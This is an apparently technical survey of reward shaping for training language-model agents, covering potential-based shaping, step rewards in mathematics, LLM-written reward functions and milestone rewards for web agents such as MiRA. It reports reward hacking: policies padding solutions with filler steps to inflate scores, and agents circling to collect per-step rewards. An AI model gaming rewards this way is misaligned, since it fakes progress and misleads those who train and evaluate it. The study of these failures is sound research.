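$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\,(G - \Phi(s))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\,G\big] - \Phi(s)\sum_a \nabla \pi(a|s)$$

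The last sum is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total amount. The potential therefore has no effect on the expected update.

Suppose is unnecessary here because the example can be stated directly. A policy that never succeeds might reach a state with a score of 0.6, where it chooses action A a quarter of the time and action B otherwise. The shaped return is −0.6 for both actions. When the policy chooses A, training lowers the model's raw score for A by an amount proportional to 0.45. When it chooses B, training raises the raw score for A by an amount proportional to 0.15. Since the policy chooses B three times as often, these changes average out to zero. The individual updates are noise and contain no information about which action is better.

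Partial credit that gives rollouts with wrong answers to the same question different total rewards therefore violates at least one of the theorem's conditions. InfoFlow breaks the condition on the final state, and the web agent MiRA also departs from the theorem. Both approaches can change the best policy, but they provide a signal from groups in which every rollout fails. Other researchers have looked for partial credit that ranks failures without changing the best policy.

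### Where the theorem still helps

These results seem to leave no way for potential-based shaping to speed up learning, yet Ng and colleagues report that it substantially reduced learning time. One of their tasks even had sub-goals. An agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and every step cost 1 point. Their potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

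where *n* is the number of flags collected and *t* is a rough estimate of the steps the journey takes. If *t* is 20, the score rises from −18 to −14 when the agent picks up the first flag.

The shaping helps through the value function, an estimate of the future reward from each state that many reinforcement learning methods learn during training. These methods can score an action immediately by adding the reward it earned to the estimated value of the next state and subtracting the estimated value of the current one. If all the estimates are zero at the start of training, an action that picks up a flag gets a positive score because it earned a bonus, even if the agent has never reached the goal.

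As training continues, the estimates come to include the later repayment. The value of each state falls from *V*(*s*) to *V*(*s*) − Φ(*s*), and with γ = 1 the judgement of an action becomes

$$r + \big[\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \big[V(s') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - \Phi(s)\big] = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

The potential cancels out again, so it works as a temporary hint that can lead the agent to its first success before the value function learns to offset it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved a precise version of this for several learning algorithms. An agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates are set according to the potential. GRPO has no value function to initialize, so it doesn't get this benefit.

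The other benefit is lower variance, which any method that credits steps separately can get. Suppose an agent has reached a state from which it will succeed 80% of the time, whatever it does next. The noise in its updates grows with the average squared return, which is 0.8 if success is worth 1. If the state has a potential of 0.8, the return becomes 0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure, and the average square falls to 0.16. The best potential for reducing variance is close to the true expected reward, so a sub-goal score reduces variance only to the extent that it tracks the chance of success. For a policy that always fails, the best score is zero everywhere.

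Finding a good potential is a practical problem. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's own current value estimates as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to write one. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a small vision-language model to label which of two images shows a robot closer to its goal, and train a potential on the labels. Wrong labels can slow the robot's learning, but they can't change which policy is best.

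Müller and Kudenko also keep the potential below 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1 and the potential drops to zero there, so the last step earns at least 0.1. If a state next to the goal had a potential of 2, the step into the goal would earn −1. The theorem would still hold, but an agent with poor value estimates might learn to avoid the goal for a long time.

The measured benefits vary. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only slightly on a humanoid robot but were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards. A common remedy for rare rewards is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They tested several methods that convert this bonus into a form that preserves the best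 policy, and none outperformed the plain bonus. One of these methods gives the bonuses during the game and subtracts them all on the last step, much as the theorem requires for a potential. Their own method, which changes the bonus only where it would alter which action is best, did better than the plain bonus.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a similar conflict in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. They showed that an earlier method, meant to turn any advice into a safe potential, could change the best policy. After they corrected the error, the method was safe, but good advice no longer sped up learning. They instead propose using the advice directly and reducing its influence to zero during training, so that by the end the agent learns from the original reward alone.

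### Repeated steps in mathematics

Process rewards for mathematical reasoning produced the same behaviour in language models as in the bicycle example. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on mathematics problems with a reward for the correct answer and a score from a second model for each reasoning step. In the second model's training data, a step was labelled correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer.

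The policy learned to write more and more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with lines such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. It ended with single words and an emoji. Even a step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13, and since no score was negative, every additional step increased the reward. The total for this solution was 146.42. In the main training set-up, a correct answer counted for 5, less than six well-scored steps.

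Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 earns 0 and one that scores 0.2 loses 0.3, so extra steps cannot raise the total. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current step's. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

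| Reward in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| With raw step scores | 11.16 |
| With normalised step scores | 12.36 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The figure for raw step scores comes from the end of the first of five passes through the training data, and performance deteriorated after that. Normalising the scores, as in *DeepSeekMath*, delayed the decline, but accuracy still fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five. The later decline fits the mechanism, because a step that scores above average still earns a positive reward after normalisation, and the policy can write any number of such steps. Gao and colleagues also calculated the rewards for correct solutions padded with repetition, and found that the padded version could still earn a higher total even with a penalty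 for each step.

Delta resembles the shaping in the 1999 theorem but reverses the subtraction. With potential-based shaping, the bonuses from a step onwards add up to the negative of the score before that step, which the step can't change. With Delta, they add up to the step's own score, however many steps follow. This stops the padding and still favours one step over another in a failed solution, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. For example, with a weight of 5 on the correct answer, a step that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points gains 0.5 in expected reward, so a rival step with a score 0.6 higher would earn more.

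The remedies clearly prevented the collapse. It is less certain whether step scores then add anything to a reward for correct answers. The combined version is 0.86 points ahead, but the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points if the two models had answered separate samples of 5,000 questions, the size of the MATH test set. However, Gao and colleagues saw improvements in all but one of their comparisons across six models.

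*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) scores each point in a solution by the average accuracy of the answers reached from there. This score is never negative, so using it directly as a reward would not penalise useless steps. The method instead rewards the change in accuracy from one step to the next, which is close to using the chance of success as a potential. Most of these changes were zero, because a solution often needs several steps before its chance of success improves, so the reward was sparse again. To fix this, the method looks a limited number of steps ahead and passes part of a later change back to the steps before it. Several steps can then earn credit for the same improvement, so the bonuses no longer telescope.

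*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a broader failure. Its experiments covered several ways of dividing a solution into steps and several sources of scores, including language-model judges and rules that checked the values of intermediate variables. Checking those values is close to rewarding named sub-goals. None of the designs gave a useful learning signal on either of two datasets with any of three model sizes. Plausible rewards for linear algebra and logical inference also differed substantially, so each type of task would have needed its own design.

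### When a language model writes the reward

Designers can also ask a language model to write the whole reward function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* for small neural-network agents in simple grid worlds, such as DoorKey-8×8, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a description of the task and wrote a reward function as a short program.

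One of these programs gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step, so fifty steps added up to the maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles collecting these rewards and solved the task about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, and it is the same failure as the bicycle problem from 28 years earlier. The other common failure was that the language model made errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions.

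In a second version of the procedure, the agent trained for 500 episodes with the new reward. The language model then received the results, along with warnings about likely faults, and revised its program up to three times. The table gives average success rates in percent over ten training runs.

| Task | No shaping | First program | Revised program | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
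| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Shaping helped a great deal on the first two tasks, which have clear sub-goals that the agent rarely completes by chance. On the other two, the agent did best without shaping. The first program's average on DoorKey-8×8 combines runs that nearly always succeeded with runs that nearly always failed. When Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five programs and five random seeds, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

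Much of the apparent benefit of revision came from better instructions. In a further test, the language model received a full description of the environment and a list of common faults before writing its first program. Haiku's first programs for DoorKey-8×8 reached 79.2%, and revision raised this to 94.6%. But on KeyCorridor, revision lowered the average from 52.1% to 46.5%. Wang and colleagues also made this comparison with two stronger models, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

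Detecting reward hacking automatically was also difficult. Their rule raised a warning when the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time. An agent that is still learning can also meet both conditions. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which suggests that false alarms had led the language model to spoil rewards that were working.

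### A guarantee for proposed sub-goals

None of the rewards in that study had to be potential-based. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba try to combine sub-goals from a language model with the 1999 guarantee in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026). The language model proposes a list of sub-goals, and the agent works on one at a time. The language model also rates progress on the current sub-goal from 0 to 1, and this rating is the potential. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that errors in the ratings, in any state, do not change the best policy.

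The paper's formula does not quite achieve this, because each bonus compares the agent's progress before and after a step on the same sub-goal. Suppose the agent's progress on finding a key rises from 0 to 1, which earns 1 point. The system then moves on to the door, where progress starts at 0. No later bonus subtracts the point for the key, so the agent keeps a net gain from each completed sub-goal, and the sum doesn't telescope. To meet the theorem's conditions, the bonus on the step that finishes a sub-goal would have to use the rating for the next one. A better potential would also count the sub-goals already completed, as the flag example does, so that the score doesn't fall when the agent makes progress.

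The final state causes a further problem. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a task with three states and γ = 0.9, in which the agent can walk to a goal worth 1 or stay at the start and lose 0.1 per step. The best policy was the same under all four potentials they tried. But when the potential was 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy fell from 0.90 to 0.71, and it would have fallen to −0.10 if the goal had a potential of zero. With a potential of −3 everywhere, including the goal, each step would earn a bonus of 0.3, so staying at the start forever would be worth 2.0, more than the 1.47 for walking to the goal. Ratings between 0 and 1 rule out this case, but Hounwanou and colleagues state their result for any bounded potential.

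Hounwanou and colleagues did not test the shaping in their pilot experiment, because rating every step would have taken weeks on the available hardware. They switched the bonuses off and gave the agent only the text of its current sub-goal. On a smaller version of the DoorKey task, with three runs per agent, this agent succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary agent. The confidence intervals overlap, and both agents had far less training than the task normally needs.

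The system never recorded the agent completing a sub-goal. The program that checked for completion looked for phrases such as "pick up" and "unlock the door", but the language model had written sub-goals like "Turn left to face the wall". In a separate test on 20 tasks, the model's plans covered 54.8% of the sub-goals that a person had listed and added more than five others per plan. If the bonuses had been switched on, the agent would have spent every episode earning credit for progress on the first item of its plan.

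## Milestones for web tasks in MiRA

Like that pilot, MiRA, a Google DeepMind system for training web agents, uses a language model to propose sub-goals and gives the agent a bonus equal to the change in a progress score. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) introduced MiRA in March in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and revised their account in November in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*. They trained agents with the bonuses, so their results show how the bonuses affect success on the final task.

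The tasks come from WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, the code-hosting site GitLab, an online shop, the shop's administration pages and a map. Most of the tests use WebArena-Lite, a human-checked subset of 165 tasks. Wang and colleagues chose to reward milestones, their word for sub-goals, because existing agents often got stuck midway, typically by repeating the same few actions. This accounted for between 42% and 49% of the failures they analysed.

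### Four milestones for every task

Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the task and a screenshot of the starting page, and must split the task into exactly four milestones. One task is to like every submission by the user CameronKelsey in the forum's "earthporn" section. Gemini's milestones are to go to that section, search for the user's posts, like the first one, and repeat this for all other visible posts. The number of milestones doesn't change with the length of the task, whereas *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) describes milestones that adapt during training.

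After a rollout, Gemini also acts as the checker and marks which milestones the agent had completed at each step. These marks alone would give a score that jumps four times and is otherwise flat. Wang and colleagues therefore spread each jump evenly over the steps that led to it. If the agent completes milestone *j* of *K* at step *t*ⱼ and the next one at step *t*ⱼ₊₁, its progress at a step *t* in between is

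$$p_t = \frac{1}{K}\left(j + \frac{t - t_j}{t_{j+1} - t_j}\right)$$

Unlike the others, the last stretch runs to the end of the rollout even if the agent completes the final milestone earlier, because the agent may still need to check its work and exit.

Suppose an agent succeeds at the liking task in ten actions. It reaches the right section with action 2, finds the user's posts with action 4, likes the first post with action 5 and the last with action 8, and then checks the page and exits. The table shows its progress and what each action would earn at MiRA's weight of 0.3.

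| Actions | What the agent does | Progress afterwards | Bonus per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Goes to the section | 0.25 | 0.0375 |
| 3–4 | Finds the user's posts | 0.50 | 0.0375 |
| 5 | Likes the first post | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 6–10 | Likes the rest, checks and exits | 1.00 | 0.015 |

Every milestone is worth a quarter of the total, so an action earns more when its milestone takes fewer steps. The first like earns five times as much as each later one, although the task requires all of them. Wang and colleagues leave progress scores that reflect each milestone's difficulty for future work.

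### Predicting progress instead of counting it

The reward does not use these scores directly. A second language model, which they call the potential critic, learns to predict them from the task, the agent's past actions and the current page. If *P* is its prediction, the reward for a step is

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,\big[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big]$$

Here α is the shaping weight and *r*ₜ is the outcome reward, which also comes from a model. That model is a judge that Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained for *WebRL*, the outcome-reward system MiRA builds on. In their tests, the judge was right about 80% of the time.

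The progress network learns only from successful rollouts. Wang and colleagues collected rollouts from two other agents on 1,237 tasks and kept the successes that took fewer than 15 steps and did not repeat an action more than five times. They left out failures so that a high score would always correspond to success, so the network has to extrapolate whenever a rollout goes wrong. For example, an agent that likes the wrong user's posts takes much the same actions as a successful one, and the network may well predict high progress for it.

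Rewarding the change in the score prevents the padding that inflated rewards in mathematics. *P* always lies between 0 and 1, so the bonuses in a rollout can't add up to more than α, however many steps the agent takes. MiRA's agent doesn't seem to stretch its rollouts. It takes a median of 11 actions, compared with 12 for an agent trained with WebRL and 10 before reinforcement learning.

### Why the 1999 guarantee does not apply

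The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, and the March version stated that it does not bias the best policy. Wang and colleagues withdrew this claim in the November version but kept the same formula for the bonus.

They give two reasons. The first is that MiRA discounts later rewards with γ = 0.9 but leaves γ out of its bonus. The second is that the value network, a third model that estimates the chance of success from each state, learns only from final outcomes, so its estimates don't offset the bonus the way value estimates do in ordinary potential-based shaping.

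The effect is visible in the number that MiRA uses as an action's advantage. Writing Δ*P*ₜ for the change in predicted progress at step *t*, Wang and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$A_t = A_t^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\Big[\lambda\,\Delta P_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{u-t}\,\Delta P_u\Big]$$

The first part is what the action would get without milestones. The second part rewards progress, and λ sets the balance between the action's immediate effect and everything from that step onwards. Training pushes the policy towards actions with a high total, so progress keeps influencing the policy as long as α is above zero.

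MiRA also departs from the theorem by not resetting the score to zero at the end of a rollout. A failed rollout that reached a predicted progress of 0.75 therefore keeps its bonus, as in InfoFlow.

The same formula shows that α works differently from the weight in InfoFlow. On a task where the agent always fails, the outcome part is close to zero once the value network has learned to predict failure, and the rest is proportional to α. MiRA doesn't compare rollouts in groups, so α never cancels as the weight can in InfoFlow, and an α of 0.01 would have almost no effect.

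In a small comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained a version whose value network did learn from the shaped rewards. It succeeded on 32.8% of tasks, compared with 36.4% for the standard design and 30.9% with no progress reward. One would expect this ordering if the value network had absorbed part of the bonus. But the network also became worse at predicting which rollouts would succeed, which could equally explain the lower score. The gaps are also small for a test of this size.

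### How well milestones track success

Milestones can guide an agent only if completing them correlates with completing the task. Wang and colleagues tested this on rollouts by a MiRA-trained agent built on Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model from Google. For each rollout, they compared the share of milestones the agent completed with whether it completed the task.

The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen successful rollout completed a larger share of its milestones than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. The milestones reach 0.84, compared with 0.5 for chance. The success rate also rose with every additional milestone.

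This is a good result for ranking rollouts, but it pools rollouts from different tasks. On an easy task, an agent tends both to complete the milestones and to succeed, which raises the AUROC even if milestones barely predict which of two attempts at the same task is better. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of entity names by comparing rollouts on the same question. The AUROC also evaluates the marks from Gemini's checker, while the reward depends on the progress network's predictions.

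Two further measures count a rollout as passing only if it completed all four milestones. Precision, the share of passing rollouts that succeeded, was 0.79. Recall, the share of successful rollouts that passed, was 0.60. The smallest counts that fit the unrounded figures are 48 passing rollouts, 38 of which succeeded, and 63 successes in all. If these were the actual counts, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.66 to 0.88 for precision and 0.48 to 0.72 for recall.

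The precision implies that some failed rollouts receive credit for success. About one in five rollouts that completed every milestone still failed, and such a rollout can earn nearly the whole bonus of 0.3. In the liking task, the fourth milestone covers only the visible posts. An agent can complete all four milestones by liking everything on the first page and then exiting, but it fails the task if the next page has more posts. In another task, the last milestone is to identify the grand total of an invoice, and an agent can open the right invoice and still report the wrong number.

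The recall shows how often agents succeed without following the plan. In the March version, Wang and colleagues took the missing 40% as a sign that agents sometimes find other valid routes. The November version adds that the checker may have missed a milestone that the agent completed. Both explanations are plausible. In a sample rollout on the liking task, the agent opens the user's profile, goes to the list of submissions and upvotes a post, so it doesn't need to visit the section named in the first milestone. A task on the shopping site asks for Xbox controllers released in 2020 and 2021, and its first milestone is a search on Wikipedia. An agent that used the shop's own search box would miss that milestone.

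An agent that succeeds by an alternative route loses little reward, because the outcome reward of 1 is much larger than the bonus. Missing one milestone would lower its reward by at most 0.075 at α = 0.3. The harm could be greater during exploration, when the agent has not yet succeeded and has only the progress score to guide it. The interpolation formula also does not specify how to label a successful rollout that completed only three milestones. Its progress could stop at 0.75 or rise to 1 at the end, and only the second would teach the network that the alternative route works just as well.

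Splitting tasks into six milestones instead of three raised precision from 0.73 to 0.85 but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.56. Precision was 0.90 and recall 0.76 when Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the tasks, but they were only 0.74 and 0.52 with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Milestones are therefore less reliable for the weaker agents that most need partial credit, although some of the difference in precision may only reflect how often each agent succeeds.

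### Changing the shaping weight

Wang and colleagues tried five values of α. The last column converts the success rates into numbers of tasks out of 165.

| α | Success rate (%) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 31.5 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 36.4 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 28.5 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 25.5 | 42 |

They think a weight of 0.1 is too weak to overcome the sparse reward, while at 0.5 and above the agent overfits to milestone progress and neglects the task itself. Discounting makes this plausible. At the start of a rollout, success at the tenth action is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. In the liking example, the progress made by action 5 is worth about 0.18 at α = 0.3, but about 0.48 at α = 0.8. At the highest weight, the agent therefore gains more from quickly reaching the third milestone than from finishing the task.

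However, the sweep records only success rates, not milestone completion. If the agent had overfitted to milestones, its milestone completion would have stayed high or risen while its success fell. A large α also magnifies every error in the progress network's predictions, and it makes the training targets larger, so the policy moves further in each update. Either effect could lower success without the agent overfitting to milestones.

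The sweep also used a different set-up from the main results. MiRA trains in six phases, each with new tasks chosen to resemble recent failures, but according to the November version, the sweep did not use this full procedure. It was probably much shorter, since at α = 0 the agent scored 30.9%, exactly its score before reinforcement learning, whereas a version without the progress network reached about 35% after six phases. Qi and colleagues ran similar parameter tests for WebRL in the first phase of training. The best weight early in training may not be the best later, when the agent succeeds more often and has less use for partial credit. Wang and colleagues suggest gradually withdrawing the milestone rewards, but they have not tested this.

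Chance could explain much of the curve. The standard error of the difference between two scores is about 5 points, or somewhat less because the versions were tested on the same tasks. The gain from α = 0 to 0.3 is only 5.5 points. The drop from 0.3 to 0.8 is 10.9 points and less likely to be chance, though it compares the best of five results with the worst. The only value tested between 0.1 and 0.5 was 0.3, so the best weight could lie anywhere in that range.

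Wang and colleagues describe a held-out validation set, but they may have chosen α on the test tasks, because all five scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the final test set. If so, MiRA's final score is slightly inflated.

### What milestones added to final success

The most informative comparisons pit MiRA against training without milestone rewards.

| Model and comparison | Tasks | Without milestones (%) | MiRA (%) |
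|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, WebRL | 165 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemma, WebRL | 812 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Gemma, MiRA without the progress network | 165 | about 35 | 43.0 |
| Llama, published WebRL agent | 165 | 38.8 | 41.2 |

The two Gemma agents in the first row started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for the same six phases. Their 7.9-point gap is about one and a half standard errors if the tasks are treated as independent samples. The 6.4-point gap on all 812 tasks is stronger evidence because it is nearly three standard errors. Those tasks include the original 165 and use the same websites, so the larger test makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show that the method works on other websites.

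Removing only the progress network lowers MiRA to about 35%, almost the same as WebRL. Wang and colleagues averaged this result over three training runs, so a single unlucky run is less likely to explain the drop than in InfoFlow's ablation. MiRA also kept a 7.5-point lead when each agent had eight attempts at every task. It therefore solves some tasks that the other agent rarely or never solves, rather than only being more consistent.

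The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the milestones, though, because the progress network also learns what successful rollouts look like in general. A simpler network could predict what share of a successful rollout's steps the agent has completed, which would be 0.5 after action 5 in the liking example instead of 0.75. Its predictions would also rise from 0 to 1, and nobody would need to write or check milestones. The ablation didn't test such a network.

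The gain with Llama is smaller and less certain. It is 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points estimated from the variation between runs, so it could be chance. The training also wasn't matched in the same way, because Wang and colleagues used the released WebRL agent. Qi and colleagues had reported 42.4% for that agent in their own set-up, which is higher than MiRA's 41.2%.

The judge is another source of doubt. Relabelling the same rollouts with the judge changed the overall success rates by one or two points, which suggests that it also helped score the final tests. According to Wang and colleagues, the judge often accepts a rollout that ends on the right page without checking the details of the answer. Milestones mostly lead agents to the right page, so a lenient judge could favour MiRA. The agents' failures fit this concern. Compared with the fine-tuned starting model,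 MiRA reduced the rate of getting stuck from about 33% to 21% but raised the rate of stopping with a wrong result to about 31%.

MiRA's paper also compares it with older proprietary models: GPT-4-Turbo (17.6%), GPT-4o (13.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (23.0%). These comparisons are weak evidence about milestones, because the other models had no training on these websites and Gemma already scored 30.9% after fine-tuning on example rollouts, before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning accounts for 24.5 of the 36.6 points between the original Gemma's 6.4% and MiRA's 43.0%. Prompting can also achieve more than these older models did. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured 39.4% for OpenAI's o3 on the same 165 tasks.

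Wei and colleagues trained their own agent, WebAgent-R1, from Llama 3.1 with a multi-turn form of GRPO and only an outcome reward. It reached 44.8%, higher than either of MiRA's agents. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the evaluation set-ups differ and WebAgent-R1 trained on the other 647 WebArena tasks, while MiRA used tasks written by Gemini. But an outcome reward can evidently take a small model well past the 35% that MiRA's matched baseline reached, and milestones might add less to a stronger baseline.

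## Partial credit that keeps the same best policy

InfoFlow and MiRA let an agent keep its partial credit after a failure, which gives failed rollouts different rewards but can also change the best policy. In September 2026, Fu, Frans and colleagues introduced progressive point matching, which avoids this conflict for tasks that an agent could, in principle, solve every time. They tested it mainly on mathematics, where a written solution supplies the sub-goals.

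### Points from a reference solution

Progressive point matching needs one correct reference solution to each problem. A language model turns it into a list of reasoning points, short statements that a rollout either contains or doesn't. For example, one puzzle about animal populations has many irrelevant quantities, but its solution has only four points: Pine Ridge has 4 adult eagles, Beverly Forest has 8, Beverly Forest therefore has 8 adult animals in all, and the agent gives 8 as its final answer in the required format.

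A second language model acts as the judge. It reads a rollout in segments and marks the points the agent has reached by the end of each one. A segment is one turn or, if the task has no turns, a fixed number of tokens. The agent's progress is the share of points reached so far, and each segment earns the increase in progress, so reaching the same point again earns nothing. If the agent finds both eagle counts in the first segment and the total in the second, the segments earn 0.5 and 0.25.

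### Credit for an unexpected route

A plain count can penalise an agent for solving the problem in its own way. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a 2025 AIME problem that illustrates this. The task is to count the pairs of integers *x* and *y* between −100 and 100 for which 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side equals (4*x* − 3*y*)(3*x* + 2*y*), so every solution lies on one of two lines. One line has 51 solutions and the other has 67. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

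A reference solution of this kind has five points, which depend on each other as follows:

$$\text{factorisation} \;\to\; \{51 \text{ pairs},\;\; 67 \text{ pairs},\;\; \text{shared pair}\} \;\to\; 117$$

An agent that can run code could skip the first four points by testing all 40,401 pairs with a short program. Another agent might follow the reference solution but forget the shared pair and answer 118.

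| Rollout | Points reached | Plain count | With the shortcut rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorises, answers 118 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tests every pair, answers 117 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With a plain count, the wrong answer earns three times as much as the right one. The shortcut rule corrects this by giving full credit once the agent reaches the goal, no matter which points it skipped.

Clay and colleagues used a similar rule. A correct answer earned 1 however the model reached it, and an incorrect answer could earn up to 0.6 in total for reaching five milestones. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with an outcome reward, and 92.2% after training with partial credit. They trained and tested on the same problem, so the model may simply have learned the answer, but it had the same opportunity with the outcome reward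 and still failed about nine times in ten.

Giving full credit for reaching the goal also rewards lucky guesses and faulty arguments that end in the right number. *Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) instead scores the soundness of the whole solution. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This reward is designed to score some correct answers higher than others, whereas outcome rewards and progressive point matching score them all the same.

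### Why the best policies coincide

Let φ_T be the agent's progress at the end of a rollout. The increases telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so φ_T is also the rollout's total reward. With the shortcut rule, φ_T is 1 if the agent reaches the goal. If it doesn't, at least one of the *n* points is missing, so φ_T is at most (*n* − 1)/*n*. A policy with success rate *p* therefore has an average reward *J* between two limits:

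$$p \;\le\; J \;\le\; p + (1-p)\,\frac{n-1}{n} \;=\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The upper limit is below 1 whenever *p* is below 1, so a policy earns an average of 1 only if it always succeeds. If such a policy exists, the highest possible value of both *p* and *J* is 1, so the two rewards have the same best policies.

The 1999 theorem allows exceptions like this one, which depend on facts about the environment. This exception requires that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

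The proof also requires every correct answer to receive full credit, which is harder to arrange in practice. Fu and colleagues ask a language model to write rules for which points make others redundant, so that a rollout gets credit for earlier steps it has clearly gone beyond. Their prompt tells the model not to treat specific derivations or case analyses as redundant just because the final answer is present. In the prompt's worked example, following the rules back from the final answer covers only nine of the ten points. Unless the system gives full credit for the answer directly, an agent that reaches the correct answer by a new method would earn 0.9, and the lower limit on *J* would no longer hold.

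### When no policy always succeeds

Suppose an agent has too few tokens to finish the AIME problem reliably, and only two policies are available. Under the careful policy, the agent factorises the equation, counts both lines and notices the shared pair, but always runs out of tokens before giving the total. Under the fast policy, it writes a program that finds the answer 60% of the time, and otherwise it reaches no points.

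| Policy | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0% | 0.8 |
| Fast | 60% | 0.6 |

An outcome reward favors the fast policy, while progressive point matching favors the careful one, even though it never answers the question. Adding the outcome reward to the progress reward makes the fast policy score higher in this case, with an average of 1.2 against 0.8 for the careful one. But if the fast policy succeeded less than 40% of the time, the careful one would still score higher.

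If a third policy always succeeded, both rewards would rank it first but still disagree about the other two. The guarantee covers only which policy ranks first, whereas potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking. The limits above imply that a policy with average reward *J* on a problem with *n* points has a success rate of at least 1 − *n*(1 − *J*). With ten points, this bound is above zero only when the average reward exceeds 0.9, and an average of 0.95 guarantees only 50% success.

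For a single problem with a fixed answer, a perfect policy always exists in principle, since it only has to write that answer, such as "117". Training may still not reach a policy that always succeeds, because one network has to handle thousands of problems and training changes it in small steps, starting from policies that mostly fail. An agent that searches the live web may also face pages that change or fail to load.

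### How quickly the signal fades

Fu and colleagues also proved a result about how much an agent can learn from each rollout. Each rollout gives an estimate of how to change the model, and these estimates vary because the policy acts at random. The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average estimate divided by the standard deviation of the estimates. Averaging over *N* rollouts multiplies the ratio by √*N*.

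In their model, a task has *n* points, the policy attempts one in each turn, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. With an outcome reward, a fraction *pⁿ* of rollouts earn anything. The average suggestion shrinks in proportion to *pⁿ*, but the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to *p*^(*n*/2), so the ratio of the average to the standard deviation falls as *p*^(*n*/2).

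Partial credit for the whole rollout does better because failed rollouts also provide information. But every turn receives the same credit, even for points it didn't affect, and this noise makes the ratio fall as *n*^(−1/2). Turn-level credit rewards each turn only for its own point. The ratio then stays roughly constant if each step depends on the previous one, and grows as √*n* if the parts are independent.

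These formulas give only rates of change. Exact values follow from Fu and colleagues' equations in the simplest case, where a single parameter sets the chance of success at every step. The table applies these equations to a chain of dependent steps with *p* = 0.8.

| Steps | Outcome reward | Whole-rollout credit | Turn-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
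| 40 | 0.012 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

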